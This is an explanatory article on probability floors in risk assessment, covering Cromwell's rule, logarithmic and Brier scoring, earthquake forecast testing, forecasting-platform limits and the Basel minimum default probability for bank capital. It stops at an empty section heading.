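# Minimum probability floors in automated risk assessment and their justification

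## What a probability floor is and what it does to a decision

A probability floor is a rule that every outcome, or every outcome of a given kind, must receive at least a stated positive probability. Bank supervisors, nuclear safety analysts, forecasters and statisticians all use such rules, though few of them use the name. Analysts usually apply a floor when a model, or a record with no failures, yields a probability that is zero or too small to check by counting how often the outcome occurs. They replace that figure with a larger one, which can change which action looks best.

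### Probability and expected value

The statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, explained probability through a choice between two gambles with the same prize. In the first, a person wins if a ball drawn at random from an urn of *a* white balls and *b* black ones is white. In the second, they win if some uncertain event happens. If they have no preference between the two gambles, their probability for the event is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A probability of one in a million therefore corresponds to an urn of a million balls, only one of which is white.

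Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add. Lindley gives the example of a geneticist who knows that a plant must be red, pink or white. Giving red a probability of 0.4 and pink 0.2 commits her to a probability of 0.6 that the plant is red or pink.

The expected value of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. When the outcomes are harms, expected loss is easier to use. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 500 units is an expected loss of 5. Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, treats the decision with the smallest expected loss as the best one. A floor changes the probability by which the loss is multiplied, so its effect on the expected loss grows with the size of the loss.

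### Why a zero never moves

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

p(*H* given *E*) = p(*E* given *H*) × p(*H*) / p(*E*).

If the prior probability p(*H*) is zero, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior probability of zero, however well the hypothesis accounts for the evidence. Lindley thought it unreasonably rigid to hold to zero despite strong contrary data. He therefore proposed an extra requirement that if a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them has probability zero. Data can then eventually make the true value almost certain.

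Lindley named the requirement Cromwell's rule, after a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650. Cromwell wanted the church to drop its support for Charles II, and he asked its members to think it possible that they might be mistaken (Understanding Uncertainty, *Cromwell's Law*). Lindley's best-known illustration comes from his book *Making Decisions*, where he advised decision-makers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese" (reprinted in Statistics How To, *Cromwell's rule*). He thought one in a million was enough, but a decision-maker who assigned zero would remain unconvinced even if an army of astronauts came home with samples of the cheese.

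A second example, which John D. Cook takes from a book by the statistician Jim Berger, is a drunk man who claims that he can predict coin tosses and gets ten out of ten right. Suppose that a real power would make him right every time. Each correct guess is then twice as probable if he has the power as if he is guessing, so it doubles the odds that he has it. An observer who starts at one in a million reaches about one in a thousand after ten correct guesses, roughly even odds after twenty, and about a thousand to one in favour after thirty, although a sensible observer would also be looking for a trick coin long before then. An observer who starts at zero stays there however many guesses are correct. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* gives the general rule that prior odds of 0 to 1, multiplied by any finite ratio, are still 0 to 1.

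The same arithmetic shows that Cromwell's rule, which forbids a probability of zero, gives almost no help in deciding how far above zero to set a floor. If the observer had started at one in a billion, ten more correct guesses would have made up the difference, so almost any positive number is enough for someone who only wants to remain able to learn. The choice matters far more for expected loss, which is proportional to the probability. Moving from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies it by a thousand.

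The rule also has exceptions. Lindley did not apply it to questions that logic can settle, such as the millionth digit of pi, which a long and accurate calculation establishes. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) also confines it to empirical hypotheses, while Arbital notes that some people would extend it to logical facts. Evidence can sometimes reduce a probability to zero too. A two-headed coin cannot land tails, so a single tail refutes the hypothesis that the coin has two heads. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) allows for such cases by applying the rule only to the probabilities of hypotheses, so a hypothesis may still give some evidence a probability of zero.

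The difficulty remains when a range of probabilities replaces a single number. Some statisticians describe ignorance by a lower and an upper probability, and a person who knows nothing about a hypothesis would give it the whole range from 0 to 1. Under the standard extension of Bayes' theorem to ranges, a lower probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) treats this as a reason to update such ranges by a non-Bayesian method.

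A model can also assign zero probability to possibilities without its user noticing. Lindley imagines a scientist who assumes that a sequence of ones and zeros behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit a one-half chance of being a one, because fixing the chance at one half gave every other value zero probability. Treating the chance as unknown solves this problem, but if the data then alternate strictly between zero and one, the forecast is again about one half, even though the next digit is obvious. A richer model can handle alternation but fails on the next pattern. Lindley advised working with a simplified model, including its zero probabilities, and being ready to abandon it when the data look wrong.

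### Scores and unknown causes

Besides the ability to learn, another reason for a floor is that forecasters may be scored on the probabilities they gave. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The penalty is 0.7 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred and 13.8 for one in a million. For a probability of zero it is infinite, and the forecaster's average penalty then stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. A floor of one in a million limits the penalty for any forecast to 13.8.

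This reason depends on the choice of score. Lindley describes a rule due to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, under which a forecaster who states *x* receives a penalty of (*x* − 1)² if the event happens and *x*² if it does not. If the event happens, a forecast of zero receives a penalty of 1, only slightly more than the 0.98 for a forecast of 0.01. The forecaster therefore has no unlimited penalty to guard against.

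The remaining reason is that a calculation covers only the causes its author thought of, and is only as good as its reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this as an equation. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then

p(*X*) = p(*X* given *A*) × p(*A*) + p(*X* given not-*A*) × p(not-*A*).

A safety report supplies only p(*X* given *A*), the probability of catastrophe *X* if the report's argument *A* is sound. In one example, that probability is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Multiplying the last two gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Even a report's conclusion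 that a catastrophe is impossible holds only if its argument is sound.

Lindley had used nearly the same decomposition to reach a more reassuring conclusion. He showed that if a model has only a small probability *e* of being wrong, relying on it shifts any probability by less than 2*e*, so one may usually proceed as if the model were true. Both results are correct. If *e* is one in a thousand, the possible shift is under 0.002, which hardly matters to a forecast of 30 per cent. But that bound is two million times as large as a calculated risk of one in a billion.

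### Clipping and residual terms

There are two main ways to apply a floor. Clipping replaces any probability below the floor *f* with the floor itself, so a calculated probability *p* becomes the larger of *p* and *f*. A residual term is a small probability *r* that the analyst adds to *p* to account for causes the model leaves out, which gives *p* + *r*. Either way, if the rare outcome's probability rises, the combined probability of the other outcomes must fall by the same amount to keep the total at 1.

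The two methods treat a choice between actions differently, though they can look interchangeable when there is only one risk to assess. Suppose the calculated risk of catastrophe is one in a billion for action A and one in ten million for action B, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of a billion units. The floor, or the residual, is one in a million.

| Method | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B | Difference |
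|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated risk only | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Clipping at one in a million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Residual of one in a million | 1,001 | 1,100 | 99 |

After clipping, a decision-maker can no longer tell that A is a hundred times safer than B by the original calculation. This does practical harm if the safer action costs more. Suppose A costs 50 units more to carry out. On the calculated risks, A is still the better choice, with a total of 51 against 100 for B. Adding the residual raises the totals to 1,051 and 1,100, so A remains better. Clipping makes them 1,050 and 1,000, so the floor leads a cautious decision-maker to choose B, the more dangerous action.

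Adding the same residual *r* to every option's probability leaves the ranking unchanged. If the loss is *L*, the expected losses are (*p*₁ + *r*)*L* and (*p*₂ + *r*)*L*, and *r* cancels in their difference. The equation from Ord and colleagues gives almost the same answer. It also multiplies the calculated risk by p(*A*), which is slightly less than 1, so with their figures the difference between the two actions would be 98.9 instead of 99.

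Here "equally" means that unknown causes threaten each option to the same degree and that the catastrophe is equally bad under each. Consider a third option, doing nothing, which forgoes a benefit worth 500 units and has no calculated risk. If the residual applies to it too, its expected cost is 1,500, and A remains the best choice at 1,051. If the analyst decides that unknown causes can lead to catastrophe only when someone acts, its expected cost is 500, and doing nothing becomes the best choice. The decision then depends on the size of the residual, which nobody has measured, and on the analyst's judgement about which options it applies to.

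### How many outcomes, and how finely divided

A uniform floor also limits how many mutually exclusive outcomes there can be, because their probabilities add. If each of *n* such outcomes has probability at least *f*, their total is at least *nf*, and since the total cannot exceed 1, there can be at most 1/*f* of them. A floor of one in a million allows at most a million outcomes. A lottery with ten million tickets and one winner exceeds that limit. Each ticket has a true chance of one in ten million, and raising every one to the floor would make the probabilities sum to 10. Regularity, the philosophical thesis that every possible outcome should have a probability above zero, avoids this limit because it sets no common minimum.

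A probability floor causes problems well before the floors add up to 100 per cent. Raising fifty thousand remote possibilities to one in a million each uses up 5 per cent of the total probability, and that 5 per cent has to come from outcomes for which there is evidence.

The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose a catastrophe has a calculated probability of one in a hundred million and the floor is one in a million. If the analyst enters it as a single outcome, the floor raises its probability to one in a million. If the analyst splits it into ten kinds, each with a tenth of the calculated probability, the floor raises each kind to one in a million and the total to one in a hundred thousand. For a loss of a billion units, the split raises the expected loss from 1,000 to 10,000 units, even though the evidence is the same. Without a floor, the ten probabilities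 would still add up to one in a hundred million. Adding a residual to each kind separately causes the same problem as clipping, but adding a single residual for the whole class avoids it. Any usable floor therefore needs a fixed list of the outcomes it applies to.

### Thresholds, cut-offs and confidence bounds

Several other numbers in risk assessment resemble floors but serve different purposes. One is the action threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a decision-maker refuses an action or requires a safeguard. Aircraft certification has a well-known one. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites a rate of one in a billion for catastrophic failures in one category of vertical take-off aircraft under European rules, compared with one in a thousand flight hours for minor failures.

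A floor changes the estimate before anyone compares it with the threshold, which is the standard the estimate has to meet. With a floor of one in a million and a threshold of one in a billion, every design fails, however good its engineering. Clipping at a level below the threshold never turns a pass into a failure. Adding a residual term tightens the standard by the size of that term, because the calculated risk and the residual together must stay within the threshold.

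A screening cut-off works in the opposite direction to a floor, because the assessor leaves out anything less probable than a stated level. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) contains one for the nuclear waste repository planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Department of Energy must exclude events with less than one chance in 100,000,000 per year of occurring, and for some of the standards it must also exclude events with up to one chance in 100,000 per year. The lower cut-off was still in the text on FindLaw as of January 2025. An excluded event just under that cut-off would have a chance of nearly one in 10,000 of occurring in the first 10,000 years after disposal. Philosophers debate a similar policy for decisions in general, called discounting small probabilities.

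An upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the data at a chosen confidence level. A reader's comment on Cook's page gives the example of ten successes in ten trials, for which the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from 0.741 to 1. The failure rate could thus be as high as 25.9 per cent, since even at that rate ten successes in a row would occur about one time in twenty. Both the bound and a floor prevent an analyst from reading a clean record as proof of zero risk, but the bound falls as the record lengthens. After a thousand trials without a failure, it is about 0.3 per cent, while a 1 per cent floor would not change.

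## Forecasts scored on the probability they gave: earthquakes and forecasting software

The logarithmic score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens, which is a reason for a floor even if nobody acts on the forecasts. It can also be used to calculate how much a floor worsens a forecast. Seismologists who compare earthquake models have had to deal with the infinite penalty, as have the people who run forecasting websites and test AI forecasters.

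### Why honest forecasts score best

The logarithmic score is ln *p*, the penalty −ln *p* with the sign reversed, so the best possible score is 0. It is measured in nats. A forecaster who gave the outcome half the probability a rival did scores 0.69 nats lower.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, illustrates this with a fair die. If the score is simply the probability given to whatever happened, a forecaster who honestly puts the chance of a six at one in six averages 0.72, but could average 0.80 by claiming 5 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for a claim of 5 per cent and about 0.50 for a claim of 30 per cent.

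The same is true of any event. If its true probability is *t* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is

*t* ln *p* + (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression as *p* changes is *t*/*p* − (1 − *t*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *t*, zero when they are equal and negative when *p* is above *t*. The average score is therefore highest at *p* = *t*. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) use this argument for earthquake forecasts in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. They also point out that if *t* is above zero, a forecast of zero has an expected score of minus infinity, because *t* multiplies ln 0 and the product is infinite however small *t* is.

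### Earthquakes in cells with no forecast

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) is an international project that collects earthquake forecasts and compares them with the earthquakes that follow. *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts* (Turcotte, Holliday and Rundle) describes the first such competition, which ran in California from 2006 to 2010. The organisers divided the region into 7,682 cells, each 0.1° of latitude by 0.1° of longitude. Modellers forecast the number of earthquakes in each cell for every 0.1-magnitude step above magnitude 4.95.

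CSEP's standard tests turn each expected number λ into probabilities with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. The log-likelihood of observing ω earthquakes in a cell is

−λ + ω ln λ − ln(ω!),

and the forecast's total score is the sum over all the cells and magnitude steps. An empty cell contributes −λ, so lowering its rate from 0.0001 to zero gains only 0.0001 nats. If one earthquake then occurs there, the cell contributes ln 0. The total is minus infinity, however well the forecast did in the other 7,681 cells, because the modeller gave zero probability to what happened.

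Modellers can prevent this by adding a small background rate to every cell. Suppose a model expects 40 earthquakes and the modeller takes 1 per cent of that total, 0.4 of an earthquake, and spreads it evenly over the 7,682 cells. Every cell then has a rate of at least 0.00005, and an earthquake in a cell that would otherwise have had a rate of zero lowers the score by about 9.9 nats. The rest of the forecast shrinks by 1 per cent, which lowers the score by at most 0.01 nats per earthquake, or 0.4 nats for all 40. That small loss is worth accepting if there is even a modest chance of an earthquake where the model would have given a rate of zero.

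Many earthquake models also smooth past earthquakes over the surrounding cells, which can keep rates positive without a separate background term. But a positive rate may still be far too low. If the smoothing follows a bell curve, the rate ten standard deviations from a past earthquake is about e⁻⁵⁰ of the rate at its centre. That rate satisfies Cromwell's rule, but an earthquake there lowers the forecast's log score by about 50 nats more than one at the centre.

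Combining models can also leave a zero in place. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested hybrids that multiply the rates of one baseline model by a factor calculated from others. If the baseline rate in a cell is zero, the hybrid rate is also zero, whatever the other models predict. Averaging the models would give a positive rate wherever at least one of them did.

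### A ten-year test in California

Bayona, Savran and colleagues tested 22 forecasts (16 hybrids and 6 original models) against the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in the California testing region from 2011 to 2020. Some of the models covered only southern California. The baseline for the hybrids was a model by Helmstetter and colleagues, which smooths small earthquakes recorded since 1981 and had done best in the first competition.

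To test a model's forecast of where earthquakes would occur, Bayona and colleagues simulated 10,000 catalogues from the forecast and checked whether the real catalogue's log-likelihood fell within the usual range for the simulated catalogues. Only one model, by Kagan and colleagues, passed this test at the 5 per cent significance level. All the models failed the Poisson test of the total number of earthquakes, mostly because they predicted too many. The decade was unusually quiet, with 40 earthquakes compared with 83 in the 1990s. None of the hybrids did significantly better than the baseline model, although some had done so on the data used to build them.

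The 30 cells with earthquakes contributed 83 per cent of the baseline model's spatial log-likelihood score, and the 7,652 empty cells contributed the other 17 per cent. One of the 30 contained three earthquakes from a 2016 swarm near Hawthorne, Nevada, and contributed about −20 nats. Under the Poisson formula, that implies a forecast of roughly 0.002 earthquakes in the cell. A forecast of 0.000001 would have contributed about −43 nats.

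Bayona and colleagues therefore also used a binary version of the test, which asks only whether a cell had any earthquakes. The Hawthorne cell then contributed about −6, and six models passed the spatial test. The binary score is less sensitive to clusters of earthquakes, which the Poisson distribution wrongly treats as independent events, but an earthquake in a cell with a forecast of zero still produces a score of minus infinity.

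### Other scores for rare events

Some seismologists wanted a score that a few unlikely earthquakes could not dominate. One proposal was the parimutuel gambling score, which treats the models' forecasts as bets against each other in every cell. If an earthquake occurs, a model's reward is its probability divided by the average of all the models' probabilities, minus 1. If none occurs, the same formula applies to the probabilities of no earthquake. A model that gave an earthquake zero probability then loses its stake of 1 instead of an infinite amount.

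However, Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper when three or more models compete, and that it can mislead even with two if modellers compare each forecast with the same reference model. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and the reference model gives 0.004. By their formula, a forecast of 0.001 scores about 0.0009 on average and zero scores about 0.0010. The score removes the infinite penalty for zero, but in this case zero is the best forecast.

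The Brier score, which uses the same squared penalty as de Finetti's rule, is proper, and its penalty has a maximum. But it treats errors very differently from the logarithmic score. If the true probability is 0.001, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002. Serafini and colleagues thought the logarithmic score might suit an alarm system, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score might suit uses where overconfidence is less dangerous. Whether a forecaster needs a floor therefore depends partly on what the forecast is for.

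Changing the score does not make up for a lack of data. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 cells, each with a true probability of 0.001, and compared the correct forecast with one that was three times too low. An analyst using confidence intervals would identify the correct forecast as better only 30 per cent of the time with the logarithmic score and 21 per cent with the Brier score. In nearly all other cases, the comparison would be inconclusive.

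Molchan (2011), in *On the Testing of Seismicity Models*, argued for testing broader features of a forecast, for instance by using coarser cells. Merging cells adds their rates, so merging a zero-rate cell with a neighbour that has a positive rate removes the zero. The test then gives less information about exactly where earthquakes will happen.

### Limits on forecasting platforms

Metaculus restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. On its Baseline score, a rescaled logarithmic score, a forecast of 50 per cent earns 0 and a perfect one would earn 100. Because of the restriction, scores range from −897 to 99.9.

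For questions with numerical answers, Metaculus instead adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, which is a residual term rather than clipping. If the answer can take only a limited number of values, the minimum for each is 0.01 divided by that number. The minimums therefore add up to 1 per cent however many values there are, whereas the total under a uniform floor grows with the number of outcomes.

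*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* (2026) evaluates over 50,000 next-day forecasts from 27 models against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between August 2007 and August 2018, an average of about 0.15 a day. A floor of 0.1 per cent looks tiny on a single question about an election, but if each of California's 7,682 cells had that floor every day, the forecast would imply seven or eight cells with an earthquake daily, about fifty times too many.

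*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that forecast events, also has a floor of 0.1 per cent, but applies it in the scoring formula. A model can state any probability, but if it gave the actual outcome less than 0.1 per cent, the formula uses 0.1 per cent instead. This caps the penalty for one forecast at 6.9 nats.

Whether a scoring system limits the forecast or the penalty affects what a forecaster should report. Suppose a yes-or-no event has a true probability of 0.2 per cent. Under a formula like that of *Forecast-Dojo*, which caps the penalty, an honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.0144 nats, while a forecast of zero has 0.0138. A forecast of zero has no penalty when the event does not happen and a capped one when it does. By the same calculation, zero is the best report for any true probability below about 0.27 per cent. Metaculus limits the forecast instead,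 so nobody can enter less than 0.1 per cent, and a forecaster who thinks the probability is 0.2 per cent still does best by reporting that figure.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark that avoids infinite penalties by scoring language models with the Brier score. The choice of score also affects models trained on it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained versions of a language model on different scores and compared them on 965 new questions. The versions trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores each did best on the score used to train them. The trained versions also gave low probabilities much more often than the original model, so a floor would affect more of their forecasts.

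### Clipping when the recorded answers are wrong

That experiment compared scores and did not test floors. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied clipping itself in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, using a mathematical model rather than measured forecasts. They were concerned with wrong answers in the benchmark. The betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions mistakenly or controversially, and an earlier project that used an AI search tool to find answers had error rates of 1 to 5 per cent.

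In the model, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each recorded answer has the same chance η of being wrong. A forecaster who always states the true probability has an average penalty of ½ + η. A forecaster who clips every forecast to the range from *c* to 1 − *c* does better if *c* is small, and the best choice is *c* = 2η/(1 + 2η). The best floor is therefore about 2 per cent when 1 per cent of answers are wrong, and about 9 per cent when 5 per cent are wrong.

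However, the gain is only 2η − ln(1 + 2η), which is 0.0002 nats at an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.005 nats at 5 per cent, compared with average penalties of more than half a nat. The best floor also depends on true probabilities being evenly spread, which they would not be in a benchmark full of rare events.

A forecaster who knew the error rate η could get a better average score than clipping gives. The recorded answer will be "yes" with probability η + (1 − 2η)*t*, and stating this probability gives the best average score for every *t*. It never falls below η, so it has a kind of floor even though no one imposed one. But this floor comes from mistakes in the records, and someone deciding whether to insure against a flood needs the probability of the flood itself, which can differ from the probability that a website will later report one.

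### Floors that shrink as data accumulate

Add-one smoothing, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a minimum that falls as the record lengthens, unlike a fixed floor. The analyst adds one imaginary observation of each possible outcome to the real ones. If an outcome occurred *k* times in *n* trials and there are *m* possible outcomes, its estimated probability is

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + *m*).

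For a yes-or-no event that has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 8 per cent after 10 trials, 0.1 per cent after 1,000 and 0.01 per cent after 10,000. A fixed floor of 1 per cent would be lower than Laplace's estimate after 10 trials but a hundred times higher after 10,000.

Add-one smoothing works badly when there are many outcomes and few observations. Suppose it is used to estimate where the next earthquake will be from the 40 earthquakes in California's 7,682 cells. Each empty cell gets a probability of only 1/7,722, but the 7,652 empty cells together get 99 per cent, because the method adds 7,682 imaginary earthquakes to the 40 real ones.

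A common variant adds a smaller number *a* to each count and gives (*k* + *a*)/(*n* + *ma*). With *a* = 0.001, the empty cells get a total probability of 16 per cent. With *a* = ½, a yes-or-no event that has never happened in *n* trials gets ½/(*n* + 1), about half of Laplace's figure. All these estimates approach the observed frequencies as data accumulate, but while data are scarce, the choice of *a* largely determines the probability of anything that has not happened yet. Earthquake models avoid part of this problem by using geography, since an earthquake is more likely in a cell next to an active fault than in one far from any.

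### What a floor costs

For an event with true probability *t*, the average loss from stating *p* instead of *t* is

*t* ln(*t*/*p*) + (1 − *t*) ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *p*)).

The table shows the result if the true probability is 0.01 per cent.

| Stated probability | Error | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times too high | 0.0095 |
| 0.1% | 10 times too high | 0.00067 |
| 0.01% | none | 0 |
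| 0.001% | 10 times too low | 0.00014 |
| 0.0001% | 100 times too low | 0.00036 |
| 0 | impossible | infinite |

When an event happens in one case out of 10,000, a forecaster whose figure is clipped to 1 per cent loses, on average, 26 times as much as one who is overconfident by a factor of a hundred. Even a forecaster with a floor of 0.1 per cent loses more than the overconfident one. In each of the 9,999 cases where the event does not happen, the forecaster with the 1 per cent floor loses about 0.01 nats for having given that outcome too little probability. In the remaining case, that forecaster gains 4.6 nats over one who gave the true probability, but this adds only 0.00046 nats to the average.

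The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, but the penalty grows very slowly as the stated probability falls towards zero. An overconfident forecaster would have to state a probability below one in 10⁴⁵ to lose as much on average as the forecaster with the 1 per cent floor. The score therefore gives a strong reason to avoid zero but almost no reason to set the floor anywhere near 1 per cent, unless the forecasts themselves are unreliable.

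If near-zero probabilities are unreliable, a floor can help, and the score can be used to decide how high to set it. Suppose a forecaster gives near-zero probabilities to a large group of events, and a floor raises them all to the same value. The group's average score is best when that value equals the share of the events that happen, so if 2 in 1,000 happen, the best value is 0.2 per cent.

But the score cannot determine this value without enough data. If each event has a true probability of 0.01 per cent, a test of 965 questions, as in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, would have a 91 per cent chance of including no event that occurs. A forecaster who always gave zero would then have a perfect score, and having no floor would score best on past data until one of these events occurred.

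Even with unlimited data, the score does not reflect how much harm the event would do or how much it would cost to prevent. Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.01 per cent would cause a loss of a million units, so the expected loss is 100. If full protection costs 50 units, it is worth buying. A decision-maker using the forecast of 1 per cent would buy it, but one using the forecast of 0.0001 per cent, which implies an expected loss of 1, would not. The 1 per cent forecast is therefore more useful in this case, despite its much worse score. If protection costs 5,000 units, a decision-maker using the 1 per cent floor would still buy it and overpay by 4,900, while one using the overconfident forecast would correctly decline.

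## Bank loans that have never defaulted: the Basel floor on default probability

Banks hold capital, mostly their shareholders' money, to absorb losses on loans. If a bank underestimates a borrower's default probability, it holds too little capital. Many large banks make these estimates themselves under internal ratings-based (IRB) rules. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, explains these rules in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005).

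A bank's safest borrowers may go many years without a default, so their observed default rate is zero. Paragraph CRE32.4 of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* therefore sets a minimum one-year default probability of 0.05 per cent for every exposure outside the sovereign class. The committee raised the minimum from 0.03 per cent in its December 2017 revisions. The rule clips low estimates, so a bank that estimates 0.01 per cent must use 0.05 per cent.

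### From default probability to capital

The Basel formula assumes that each borrower's fortunes depend partly on the general state of the economy and partly on luck of their own. A number ω, the asset correlation, gives the weight of the economy. If a borrower's average default probability is *p*, the default rate in a very bad year is

*q* = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) + √ω × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ω) ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The 0.999 means that the default rate should exceed *q* in only one year in a thousand. For large companies, the committee sets ω at about 0.24 − 0.12(1 − e⁻⁵⁰ᵖ), so it is close to 24 per cent for the safest borrowers and falls towards 12 per cent for the riskiest.

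At *p* = 0.05 per cent, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is −3.29 and ω is 0.237. The expression in the outer brackets is −2.04, so *q* is about 2 per cent, roughly forty times the average rate.

The capital requirement per unit lent is

*K* = LGD × (*q* − *p*) × *m*.

LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. The formula subtracts *p* because banks cover average losses separately. The maturity adjustment *m* raises the requirement for longer loans. For a loan of two and a half years, *m* is 1/(1 − 1.5*b*), where *b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 ln *p*)². The risk weight is 12.5 × *K*. Supervisors multiply it by the size of the loan and by a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent.

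The table applies the formula to an unsecured €100 million loan to a large company, with a maturity of two and a half years and the committee's standard LGD of 40 per cent.

| Default probability | Default rate in a very bad year | Risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.57% | 6.7% | €0.54 million |
| 0.03% | 1.38% | 12.8% | €1.03 million |
| 0.05% | 2.04% | 17.5% | €1.40 million |

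Raising the floor from 0.03 to 0.05 per cent increases the capital required for the safest loans by 36 per cent. For a borrower whose true default probability is 0.01 per cent, the current floor adds €860,000 to the capital but only €16,000 to the calculated expected loss for the year. The floor therefore affects banks mainly through the capital they must hold against a very bad year, although a fivefold increase in default probability multiplies that capital by only 2.6.

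Basel standards bind banks only after national authorities adopt them. The European Union raised its floor from 0.03 to 0.05 per cent in January 2025. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority scheduled its version of the reforms for January 2027. US regulators proposed in 2023 to stop large banks using internal models for credit-risk capital, which would leave no internal estimates for a floor to apply to.

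### What a clean record can show

Suppose a bank has made *n* loans, each with default probability *p*, and that defaults are independent. The chance of seeing no default is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound at 95 per cent is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5 per cent. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a thousand loans without a default, the bound is 0.3 per cent, six times the Basel floor. A bank needs about 6,000 default-free loans to lower the bound to 0.05 per cent, 10,000 for 0.03 per cent and 30,000 for 0.01 per cent. One default among the thousand loans raises the bound to 0.47 per cent.

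The number of loans required also depends on the confidence level. At 50 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.69/*n*, so about 1,400 loans without a default are enough to bring it down to 0.05 per cent.

### Most prudent estimation

Banks sort borrowers into grades, and the best grades often have few members. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed a way to estimate each grade's default probability from the whole portfolio's record. Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, with no defaults. They assume only that the bank has ranked the grades correctly, so that A is at least as safe as B, and B at least as safe as C.

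For grade A, the most pessimistic assumption that respects this ranking is that all three grades are equally risky. The bank can then treat its 800 borrowers as one group, which gives a 95 per cent bound of 0.37 per cent. Using only grade A's 100 borrowers would have given a bound of 3 per cent. For grade B, the most pessimistic assumption is that B is as risky as C, which leaves 700 borrowers and a bound of 0.43 per cent. The ranking does not limit how risky C can be, so the bank can use only C's 300 borrowers, and the bound is 0.99 per cent. Pluto and Tasche call this method most prudent estimation.

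Assuming that loans default independently can overstate the evidence from a year without defaults. Eight hundred loans may all have survived a good year because the economy was strong, which would make them much weaker evidence than 800 independent trials. Pluto and Tasche therefore replace (1 − *p*)ⁿ with its average over all possible states of the economy, using the same model as the Basel formula with an asset correlation of 12 per cent. In their five-year version, they also let the state of the economy in one year influence its state in the next.

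| Grade | Borrowers used | Independent, one year | Correlated, one year | Correlated, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.16% |
| B | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% | 0.18% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% |

All these bounds are at 95 per cent confidence and assume no defaults. Allowing for correlation more than triples the one-year bound for grade A, and five years without defaults reduce that higher bound to about an eighth. After those five years, the bound for grade A is 0.06 per cent at 75 per cent confidence and 0.03 per cent at 50 per cent. The Basel floor would therefore raise the estimate of a bank that chose 50 per cent confidence, but not of one that chose 75 per cent.

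Pluto and Tasche did not settle which confidence level to use. They favoured moderate levels, because the usual alternative, a simple average of past default rates, is about as likely to underestimate the true probability. They also suggested that supervisors might set a common level. The UK's rules once required banks to use an upper confidence bound but let each bank choose the level, so a bank could lower its estimate without new evidence by choosing a lower level.

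The method has other weaknesses when there are a few defaults. With two defaults in grade B and one in grade C, the portfolio's default rate is 0.375 per cent, but the bound for grade A, which had no defaults, is 0.46 per cent even at 50 per cent confidence. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling all the estimates down, but scaling them to match the observed default rate removes the caution that the method was meant to provide. And if grade B had two defaults and grade C had none, the bound for C would be lower than the bound for B, even though C is ranked as riskier.

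### Clustered defaults and a Bayesian alternative

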